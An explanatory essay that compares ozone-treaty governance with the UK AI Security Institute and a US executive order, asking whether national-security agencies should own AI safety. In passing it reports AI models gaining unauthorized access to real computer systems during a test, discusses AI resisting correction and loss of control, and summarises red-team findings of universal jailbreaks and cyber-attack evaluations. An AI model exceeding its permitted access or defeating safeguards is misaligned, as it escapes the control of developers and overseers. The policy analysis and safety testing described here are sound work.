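# Does putting national-security agencies in charge of AI safety give it resources and authority that ozone policy never needed?

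## What national-security ownership of AI safety means, and what is claimed for it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems themselves go wrong. Most of this work happens inside the companies that build AI, but since 2023 governments have also opened offices that test new models, fund research on keeping them under control and advise ministers on the results. Governments have placed these offices in different kinds of institutions, including a science ministry, a commerce department and an intelligence agency.

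National-security ownership of a risk means that defence, intelligence or nuclear-weapons agencies, or civil offices with a security mandate, decide how to assess it and what to do about it. Supporters think this gives AI safety money, knowledge and legal authority that an ordinary civil office would struggle to get. Opponents think security agencies exist to beat rivals and will put safety second. Ozone policy is a natural comparison because governments dealt with a danger to the whole planet through their environment agencies.

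### Degrees of ownership

In the arrangement with the least security involvement, a civil office does the work and draws on the expertise of security agencies. The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. In a letter to Parliament, Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, described how its scientists work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. Security agencies do not own AI safety as long as partners like these only provide expertise and the civil office decides what to test and how to act on the results.

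A civil office with a security mandate is further along the range. Kyle explained in his letter that the British body had just been renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to fit its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and that bias and freedom of speech were outside its remit. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government. No general or spy chief runs it, but its mandate determines which risks get staff and computing time, which is a large part of owning a problem.

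In its fullest form, national-security ownership puts an intelligence or defence agency in charge. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decide which AI models exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls these "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. A developer can refuse to hand a model over early but, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, cannot refuse to have the NSA judge it.

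These differences limit what we can conclude from any one case. If UK AISI has done well, that supports giving a civil office a security mandate, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen if the NSA were in charge of AI safety.

### Securitization

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. The concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of theorists around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. An actor with some authority presents an issue as an urgent threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or humanity, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the concept to American AI policy.

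Suppose a minister tells Parliament that AI could soon help a small group build a pandemic virus, and asks for the power to inspect laboratories in secret. So far this is an attempt at securitization. According to an overview of the theory at E-International Relations, the issue moves above normal politics only if the audience, here Parliament and the voters behind it, accepts the minister's case. The attempt can succeed even if the threat is not real, because securitization depends on whether people are persuaded. This is one reason the Copenhagen School regards securitization as a failure, a sign that normal politics could not cope, rather than a reward for an issue that matters.

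*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, takes from theory the premise that talk of existential risk from AI mobilises political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. The argument for security ownership is that, if this is true, a cause short of all three would be foolish to refuse the security label. But whether the resources arrive, and for whom, has to be checked against the record.

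Securitization and ownership can also occur separately. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as securitization on behalf of humanity, but it doesn't ask for a security agency to take over. Executive Order 14409 is nearly the reverse. It puts an intelligence agency in charge of a key judgement but contains very little that the Copenhagen School would recognise as an exceptional measure. The order refers only to "new national security considerations" and expressly rules out any licensing of models.

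The kind of office that writes about AI may affect how it describes the dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged the themes in twenty-five American texts from government, technical bodies and the press. They distinguished the language of threats, which involves an adversary, from the language of risks, which is about finding the causes of harm and managing them over time. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% of the tags and regulation 3.34%. The report also mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% of the tags and regulation 20.32%.

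That is what one would expect if a security mandate changes how an office sees a problem, but it is not strong evidence. The threat-heavy texts came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-heavy ones from Biden's, so the politics of the day may explain as much as the mandate does, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge. The tags also measure only wording, and an office that writes mostly about adversaries can still run good safety tests.

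### Safety and security, control and misuse

The terms "AI safety" and "AI security" overlap, and people in the field use them loosely. Safety usually means preventing harm in general, including harm from unintended faults, while security means preventing harm that somebody intends. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is airworthy. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, makes a similar distinction, based on the intent behind a risk and whether it starts inside or outside the system.

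"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks, or protecting the public from people who have AI. The Congressional Research Service gave an example of the first sense when it described an apparent American shift from safety to security in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kyle's examples were of the second. An agency that is very good at protecting AI systems could have little to offer in protecting the public from people who use them. The confusion is common enough that *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, lists agreement on terms among the field's greatest needs.

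A more useful division is between misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, for instance by getting its help to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and resists correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, covers the two in separate sections of its chapter on risks and lists loss of control under malfunctions.

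Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a mild example of the control problem. Several Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during what was meant to be a contained test of their hacking skills, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. This fits the first half of the definition, action outside what the developer intended. Resistance to correction would be much worse. Control can also be lost without any system rebelling. A House of Lords Library briefing uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or too opaque, or because they trust it too much.

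A security mandate does not exclude loss of control by definition. Security agencies might focus on misuse and neglect control because misuse, unlike a malfunction, has a culprit, and the Center for AI Policy feared this narrowing when the British institute changed its name. But ten days later Kyle acknowledged in a letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", and in October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. These are only statements, and an office's money and staff are better evidence of its priorities.

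### Four claims and one objection

The case for security ownership is really four claims, one for each of the goods it is supposed to bring.

The benefit most people think of first is money. Defence and intelligence budgets are far larger than those of civil science offices, and legislators who balk at a new regulator will often fund national security. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some people hope that its new informal line to the White House will bring it more money, while others fear that officials there will alter or mute its findings. The comparison with Britain doesn't show whether national-security ownership brings more money, because UK AISI is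 also a civil office.

The claim about expertise rests on classification. To find out whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is secret. Specialists cleared to see such information are concentrated in security agencies and their laboratories. A civil office may still be unable to judge the model's answers even if it hires excellent computer scientists.

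Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its general release, requires a company to trust that body with its most valuable product. Supporters of national-security ownership expect companies to grant access more readily to an agency that is used to keeping secrets and can protect a model from foreign spies.

The last benefit is the power to compel companies. Laws made for defence and emergencies can let a government demand information from a company or stop it from supplying a product, where a civil office might have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

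An owner may bring some of these goods and not others, so it helps to consider the claims separately. On paper, Executive Order 14409 draws on cleared expertise for its classified tests. The access it offers is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. The order provides no new money and relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it is supposed to set up. The order also disclaims any power of compulsion.

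The subordination objection is that a security agency in charge of a technology puts reducing its risks second to gaining an advantage over rivals. Someone who holds this view can accept all four benefits and be more worried as a result, because a well-funded agency with the wrong aim does more damage than a poorly funded one. The order partly supports this worry, since it sets out a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance" without ranking those aims where they conflict.

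How often safety and advantage conflict depends on what the state fears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a state which fears AI-assisted bioweapons, and makes its developers build in safeguards, protects other countries as well as itself. A state that mainly fears losing a race has reason to take less care and to avoid agreements that would slow it down. Even so, rivalry can improve safety as a side effect. If the United States makes companies guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that China cannot copy them, criminals will also find them harder to steal. Showing that a state has subordinated safety to advantage therefore requires a case where the two conflicted and the state chose advantage, not just evidence of a competitive motive.

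### Five questions for every case

The four claims and the objection lead to five questions, which apply equally to a safety institute, a weapons laboratory and a military AI office:

1. How much money did security ownership bring?
2. What expertise did it bring?
3. What access to developers and their models did it bring?
4. What power to compel did it bring?
5. What was each of these used for?

Resources and authority count here only if national-security ownership brings them to AI safety. An agency's total budget is irrelevant if none of it goes to AI safety, and access that an office had before it acquired a security mandate is not a benefit of the mandate. A legal power that nobody has used counts for something, since companies may behave better knowing it could be used, but it counts for less than one that has been used.

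Whether testing serves safety or weapons development depends on how the results are used, and that is the hardest thing to find out. A developer can use a test of a model's hacking ability to decide what to fix before release, while an intelligence agency can use the same test to identify the model that would make the best weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 has agencies look at both defensive and offensive uses. When the results are classified, outsiders may learn that the testing took place without ever learning how the results were used.

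### What "ozone policy never needed it" could mean

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty under which governments are phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to the treaty in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Every UN member state has joined it. Members have tightened it repeatedly, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

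People who say that ozone policy never needed national-security resources could mean that it got by without much money, special expertise, access to industry or legal force. In that case, we can't learn much about AI from the comparison. The ozone problem would seem to have been easy, and a supporter of security ownership can reply that AI is not.

They could also mean that ozone policy had all of these things but got them from somewhere else. This is a much more serious challenge to security ownership, because it accepts that these things are necessary but denies that a security agency has to supply them. It is also closer to the facts, since environment agencies ran ozone policy with their own money and legal powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly note that a duty to report training and test results to the government, like the one in Biden's 2023 AI order, is routine in the medicines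 and aviation industries and did not require an emergency declaration there.

The challenge is stronger for some of the goods than for others. A legislature can give a civil agency a budget, a right of inspection and the power to fine, but it can't as easily give the agency knowledge of how nuclear weapons work. Ozone scientists could publish their measurements and argue over them openly, while AI testers can't do that with some of what they need to know.

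## What money, expertise and legal power ozone policy had

The Montreal Protocol leaves phasing out chemicals to its member governments, most of which gave the job to an environment ministry or agency. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this work with help from the tax authority, the customs service and NASA. The UN Environment Programme hosts the treaty's small Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi. No defence, intelligence or nuclear-weapons agency was in charge at any level, so the money, expertise, access and legal force for ozone policy had to come from elsewhere.

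### Money

Most of the treaty's spending goes to developing countries. Since 1991 richer members have paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covers these countries' extra cost of doing without the chemicals. According to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the Fund had approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion. The pledges average about $147 million a year, without adjusting for inflation.

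The Fund's rules now also cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but are strong greenhouse gases. For HFCs, the Fund can pay for more than new machinery, including profits lost when a plant closes, compensation for the workers, patents and training for customs officers (Multilateral Fund, 2025). A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves the spending, and in 2025 both China and the United States had seats on it.

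The totals that governments announce include unspent funds from the previous period, so the new money is less than the total. The 2024–2026 budget was $965 million, but TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), written by the treaty's technical advisers, puts the new contributions at $525.6 million. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new. Many delegates thought this too little, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

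Running the treaty itself is cheap. The trust fund that pays for the Secretariat and its meetings has a 2026 budget of $5.9 million, or $6.03 million with extra atmospheric monitoring, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Trust funds for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone* (2026). A smaller fund for the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty on which the Protocol builds, adds $0.93 million. Members approved $5.77 million for the main fund for 2027, EcoPortal reported. Governments owe fixed shares, but the Secretariat cannot make them pay. At the end of April 2026, the United States owed the main fund $1.9 million, more than a third of the total outstanding.

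Together the two funds total less than the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Secretariat collects figures and organises meetings but does no testing. National agencies and the Fund do the expensive work.

The United States also taxed the chemicals, from January 1990. The statute, which Tax Notes' *Sec. 4681 Imposition of tax* reproduces, sets the tax on each pound at a base amount multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor, a measure of how much ozone it destroys relative to other chemicals. The first base amount was $1.37, about twice what the product then cost, according to ILSR, an American non-profit group. Sara Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, and its sequel, *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, reported the later rates and receipts for the US tax authority:

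| Year | Base tax per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580.2 million |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757.1 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $611.8 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515.3 million |

For example, CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, had a factor of 0.8, so its tax in 1993 was 0.8 × $3.35, or $2.68 a pound.

Over these four years the tax raised almost $2.5 billion, nearly half of what donors pledged to the Multilateral Fund in thirty-five years. But the revenue went into the Treasury's general fund, with none set aside for ozone, so it doesn't count as a budget for ozone policy.

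The tax made the chemicals expensive. Companies reported selling or using 375 million pounds of them in 1993 and 135 million in 1995. Andrew Hoerner, who has studied the tax, credits it with helping to push production well below the treaty's limit. But the EPA was cutting the legal supply in the same years, and scarcity would have raised prices anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the tax caused. Boroshok points out that the tax then captured money that would otherwise have gone to the producers.

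Ozone policy also served American commercial interests, even though civilian agencies ran it. Congress taxed imported chemicals at the same rate as American ones and refunded the tax on exports, which ILSR describes as a way to limit the harm to American manufacturers. The export refund left the limits on production in place.

### Expertise

The treaty requires its members to convene panels of experts before each review of its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Three permanent panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The last of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), dates from 1990.

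Each of TEAP's committees deals with a use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams or fire suppression. Many members are engineers at companies that make or use the products. They know whether a refrigerator factory can change its coolant, what new equipment it would need and how long the change would take. When a producer says no substitute exists, an engineer from a rival firm may be present to dispute this.

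Engineers may favour their employers' products under this arrangement, but it costs the treaty very little. The Secretariat does not pay panel members for their time, and it budgeted only $435,000 in 2026 for the panels' travel, communication and meeting costs. The members' employers or governments bear the rest.

The task force behind TEAP's 2026 funding report had eighteen members from thirteen countries, including the United States and China. Anyone may copy the report freely.

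Ozone science did borrow one aircraft design from the security world. In August and September 1987, NASA flew an ER-2, a research aircraft derived from the U-2 spy plane, from southern Chile into the ozone hole over Antarctica. Few other aircraft could carry instruments that high. Their measurements showed that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, rose steeply where ozone fell. This was strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole and that unusual winds alone could not explain it.

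Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, while the flights were still going on, so the findings influenced the later tightening of the treaty more than the treaty itself. The case gives some support to putting security agencies in charge, because an aircraft based on a spy plane's design helped settle a scientific question. But it doesn't show that a security agency had to be in charge, since NASA, a civil agency, ran the flights and its scientists published the results.

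### Reporting, trade limits and production allowances

Article 7 of the treaty requires every government to report how much of each controlled chemical its country produces, imports and exports. The original wording, printed in English in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, requires figures for 1986 as a starting point and then for every year after a country joins. Governments have to get these figures from companies, so they normally need a national reporting requirement as well.

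Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that stayed out. Under the amended text, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also agreed to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making these chemicals. A non-member could be exempted if it showed that it met the treaty's targets anyway. Most countries that used CFCs but did not make them would lose their suppliers if they stayed out.

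Legal power over individual companies came from national law. Title VI of the US Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, gave the EPA the job of phasing out production. The agency's rules (Federal Register, 1992) included prohibitions, record-keeping, quarterly reports and allowances that capped how much of a chemical each company could make. The EPA could also enter a plant and copy its records.

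DuPont shows how an allowance bound a producer. The EPA started from what each company had made in 1986 and gave DuPont a baseline of 64,849,000 kilograms of CFC-12, the coolant in most car air conditioners, according to the table of allowances at FindLaw. A yearly schedule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, then set the share of the baseline that a company could use:

- In 1994 and 1995 the share was 25%, so DuPont could make 0.25 × 64,849,000 kilograms, or about 16.2 million kilograms a year.
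- In 1996 the share was zero, and DuPont had to stop, apart from narrow exceptions such as supplies for asthma inhalers and for developing countries.

DuPont also faced a tax of $4.35 a pound, which would have come to about $155 million if it had sold its whole 1994 allowance in the United States. Exceeding the allowance could have cost far more per pound. The EPA's rules made every extra kilogram a separate violation, and the Clean Air Act allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so one extra tonne could in theory have brought a penalty of $25 million.

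These are stronger powers than anything in Executive Order 14409, and an environment agency had them because Congress wrote them into an ordinary statute.

Companies also had secrets to protect, and the tax authority left some figures out of its published tables because they would have revealed the affairs of particular businesses. The government therefore didn't need an intelligence agency to see commercially sensitive data without publishing it.

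International access was much weaker, because the treaty has no inspectors who can enter a factory and relies on government reports. But scientists can check those reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

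A similar gap exists today for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that escapes during the manufacture of a coolant. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the treaty's members encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. The members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. So even under a successful treaty, finding a discrepancy can be easier than making members explain it.

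### The prosecution of CFC smugglers

The American phase-out created a black market. By the end of 1995 about 90 million cars were on the road, and garages had replaced the CFC-12 system in only about 5,000 of them, according to Boroshok. Stockpiled CFCs sold for $28 to $40 a pound. Developing countries could still legally make new CFCs, which were much cheaper. Smugglers who brought them in also avoided the tax.

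Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled material, which importers could still bring in with the EPA's approval. Others declared that their cargo was passing through an American port on its way to Latin America, then sold it in the United States. In Miami, officials ranked CFCs as the second most valuable smuggled good, after illegal drugs.

The EPA, the Customs Service, the tax authority and the Justice Department worked on these cases together. Prosecutors used the Clean Air Act alongside older laws against smuggling, tax evasion and false statements. In one Florida case, a shipping manager who had falsified cargo papers received nearly five years in prison. In another, a company had to pay about $37 million in fines and forfeitures.

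The prosecutions show that the government used its powers. A customs service guards the border, so its work is closer to national security than an environment agency's, but in these cases it enforced limits that Congress and the EPA had set. It didn't decide how dangerous CFCs were or how fast companies had to stop making them. In 1997 the treaty's members also agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which made illegal shipments easier to spot. This requirement is now Article 4B in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

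### The armed forces as a customer

Military forces were large users of ozone-depleting chemicals. Halon 1301, a gas that puts out fires without damaging nearby equipment, protected military vehicles and aircraft. CFC-114 cooled submarines and surface ships, and the former Soviet Union used another halon in its military installations, according to Boroshok. Halons are especially damaging to ozone, and Halon 1301 had a depletion factor of 10, ten times that of the most common CFCs.

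The Pentagon also influenced which chemicals manufacturers used. Its specifications required contractors to clean electronic circuit boards with CFC-113, and many manufacturers used the same methods for their civilian products. From the late 1980s the armed forces, the EPA and electronics companies tested other ways of cleaning the boards, and the Pentagon changed its specifications. In 1992 Congress barred new defence contracts from requiring the most harmful ozone-depleting chemicals unless a senior official found that no suitable substitute existed.

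Halons were harder to give up. American companies lost their production allowances for them in 1994, so the military had to rely on existing stocks. The Defense Logistics Agency, which stores supplies for the armed forces, set up a reserve of recovered halons and CFCs in Virginia and released them for uses that had no good replacement. Aircraft still carried Halon 1301 in late 2025 because nobody had an effective alternative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

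The Clean Air Act lets the president authorise the production and use of CFC-114 and three halons at particular sites or on particular ships if national security requires it and no adequate substitute is available. The order must also be consistent with the Montreal Protocol. The military could therefore ask for an exception to the rules, but it had no general authority over them. Regulating the armed forces like other users also proved useful, because a change in their specifications affected thousands of contractors.

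### Which reading the facts support

The record indicates that ozone policy needed money, expertise, access and legal force, and got them from civil institutions. Donors pledged billions of dollars, hundreds of specialists advised the treaty, companies had to open their records, and some smugglers went to prison. By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

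A supporter of putting national-security agencies in charge can still argue that ozone policy was an easier task than AI safety because there were few producers to monitor. *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, the official table in the eCFR, divides American production of the two most common CFCs among only four companies. An agency needs fewer inspectors when it has fewer companies to watch. But AI safety may have the same advantage, since only a few companies build the most capable models.

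The availability of substitutes was a bigger advantage. Car makers and refrigerator companies could sell the same products with a different chemical in them, and some CFC producers expected to profit from the replacements. Good substitutes still had to be developed in 1987, and limits and taxes gave companies a reason to develop them. One important early group, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and developing countries are still phasing them out. An AI company that has to give up a dangerous capability may have no substitute that its customers value as much.

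The chemicals were also easy to measure. A kilogram of CFC-12 is the same in every factory, its effect on ozone is known, and instruments can detect it in the air years after its release. AI has no comparable unit of harm, so a regulator who caps the number of models, or the computing power that goes into them, can't be sure how much risk the cap removes.

The history of ozone policy is good evidence that civil agencies can inspect and punish companies, and the EU has since given a civil office legal powers over AI developers. But knowing how to make a CFC doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so ozone policy offers no example of a civil agency that had to assess classified dangers.

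## The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) allows a before-and-after comparison. It was a civil safety body for fifteen months, then received a security mandate in February 2025 while staying in the same ministry. If such a mandate brings money, expertise, access or legal power, the institute should have gained some of them afterward.

### From taskforce to institute

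In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team meant to build the state's knowledge of the largest AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Security officials were involved early. The advisory board the taskforce announced in September 2023 included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

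Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In his AI Security Institute statement to Parliament ten days later, he said the institute would launch "a new criminal misuse team" to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the defence science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ.

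Other parts of the ministry dealt with bias and freedom of speech. Kyle presented the exclusion of these topics from the institute's remit as no change, since the team was keeping to the priorities it had "always focussed on". That was mostly true, although in early 2024 the institute had published a test for bias in which language models gave people different career advice depending on their background.

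The institute stayed in the science ministry until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the ministry. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly reported that a minister had told the House of Lords the institute would also move to the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) justified breaking up the ministry by citing the government's "core economic and social agenda". The institute moved closer to the prime minister, but security was not the official reason.

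The institute's leaders have come from both national security and AI policy. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became interim director in September 2025. A year later the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. In September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce. She had earlier led a governance team at OpenAI.

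### Money, staff and pay

The AI Security Institute states on its website that it receives £66 million in funding "per financial year", a figure that people writing about the institute often repeat. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the roughly $15 million that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has this year. That is a little under $90 million, or roughly £66 million, but Transformer may have started from the same web page, so its ratio is not independent confirmation. The institute also published the figure while it was still part of the science ministry, and its budget may have changed when it moved.

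The £100 million was a starting sum for the taskforce and the £66 million is a yearly budget, so the lower figure is not a cut. When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Kyle announced no increase in his statement on the renaming.

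The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, mainly national supercomputers. The £1.5 billion is not part of its budget, and other researchers also use the machines. The government had also promised this access in 2023.

More than 100 of the institute's staff are technical specialists, many of them from AI companies and universities. Its job advertisements for these roles have offered packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the upper end is high for the British civil service. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. This weakens the argument that only security agencies can recruit the necessary experts, because the institute hired most of its specialists for their knowledge of AI,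 which is not secret.

### Access without legal power

Developers voluntarily give the institute access to models before release. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the November summit a larger group of companies and governments agreed in principle on testing before release. By the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release.

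In a typical test, the developer gives the institute's staff a nearly finished model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so they can measure what it can do. They also attack the safeguards and tell the developer which attacks worked. The developer can then fix the weaknesses and usually describes the testing in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. But the developer decides whether the fixes are good enough, and the institute cannot stop the release.

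Ministers have had several chances to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would do so. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, and promised no such powers. Three months later a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute, and Baroness Lloyd answered by describing its research. Westminster Brief records an exchange from May 2026 in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that testing before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. The minister answered that existing law already made some of those images illegal.

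In September 2026, a US request showed how easily the institute could lose its voluntary access to models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on September 22, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

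The White House backed down after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

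The episode counts against the idea that a security label secures access. The institute lost access at the request of another country's security officials, even though it had carried the label for nineteen months and its government is one of America's closest intelligence partners. A British law might have helped, for instance by making tests a condition of selling a model in Britain. But American companies would then have faced opposite demands from two governments, and might have released their models later in Britain.

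### What the tests have found

The institute's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, or "flag". It succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model had completed a task at that level.

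The second kind of test was closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

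The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly protected network once it had a way in, but leaves open whether it could beat a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that only a month later a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

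These tests become obsolete quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By December it had built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, a network that had passed a security review and contained no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same result.

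For GPT-5.6, the institute tested the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it matters a lot whether they refuse dangerous requests. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the card, the institute found "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat the safeguards across a whole class of requests, in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI fixed the ones it learned of. Transformer reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none from the American centre.

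Earlier models showed the same pattern. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 states that its testers had found weaknesses in every system they had tried. It also found progress on some kinds of malicious request, for which experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier.

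All this is safety work in the ordinary sense, because developers learned of weaknesses in time to fix them. Much of it required no classified knowledge, since private companies also employ people who can attack a computer network, and the institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Classified knowledge is more likely to matter for chemical and biological weapons.

Testing before release can also gain only limited time. The AI Security Institute has found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only once the model is available to everyone.

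### Loss of control after the renaming

When the institute changed its name, Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that it would concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. Kyle said its work "won't change". But all his examples of serious risks were of misuse, so it was reasonable to fear that the institute would neglect loss of control over AI.

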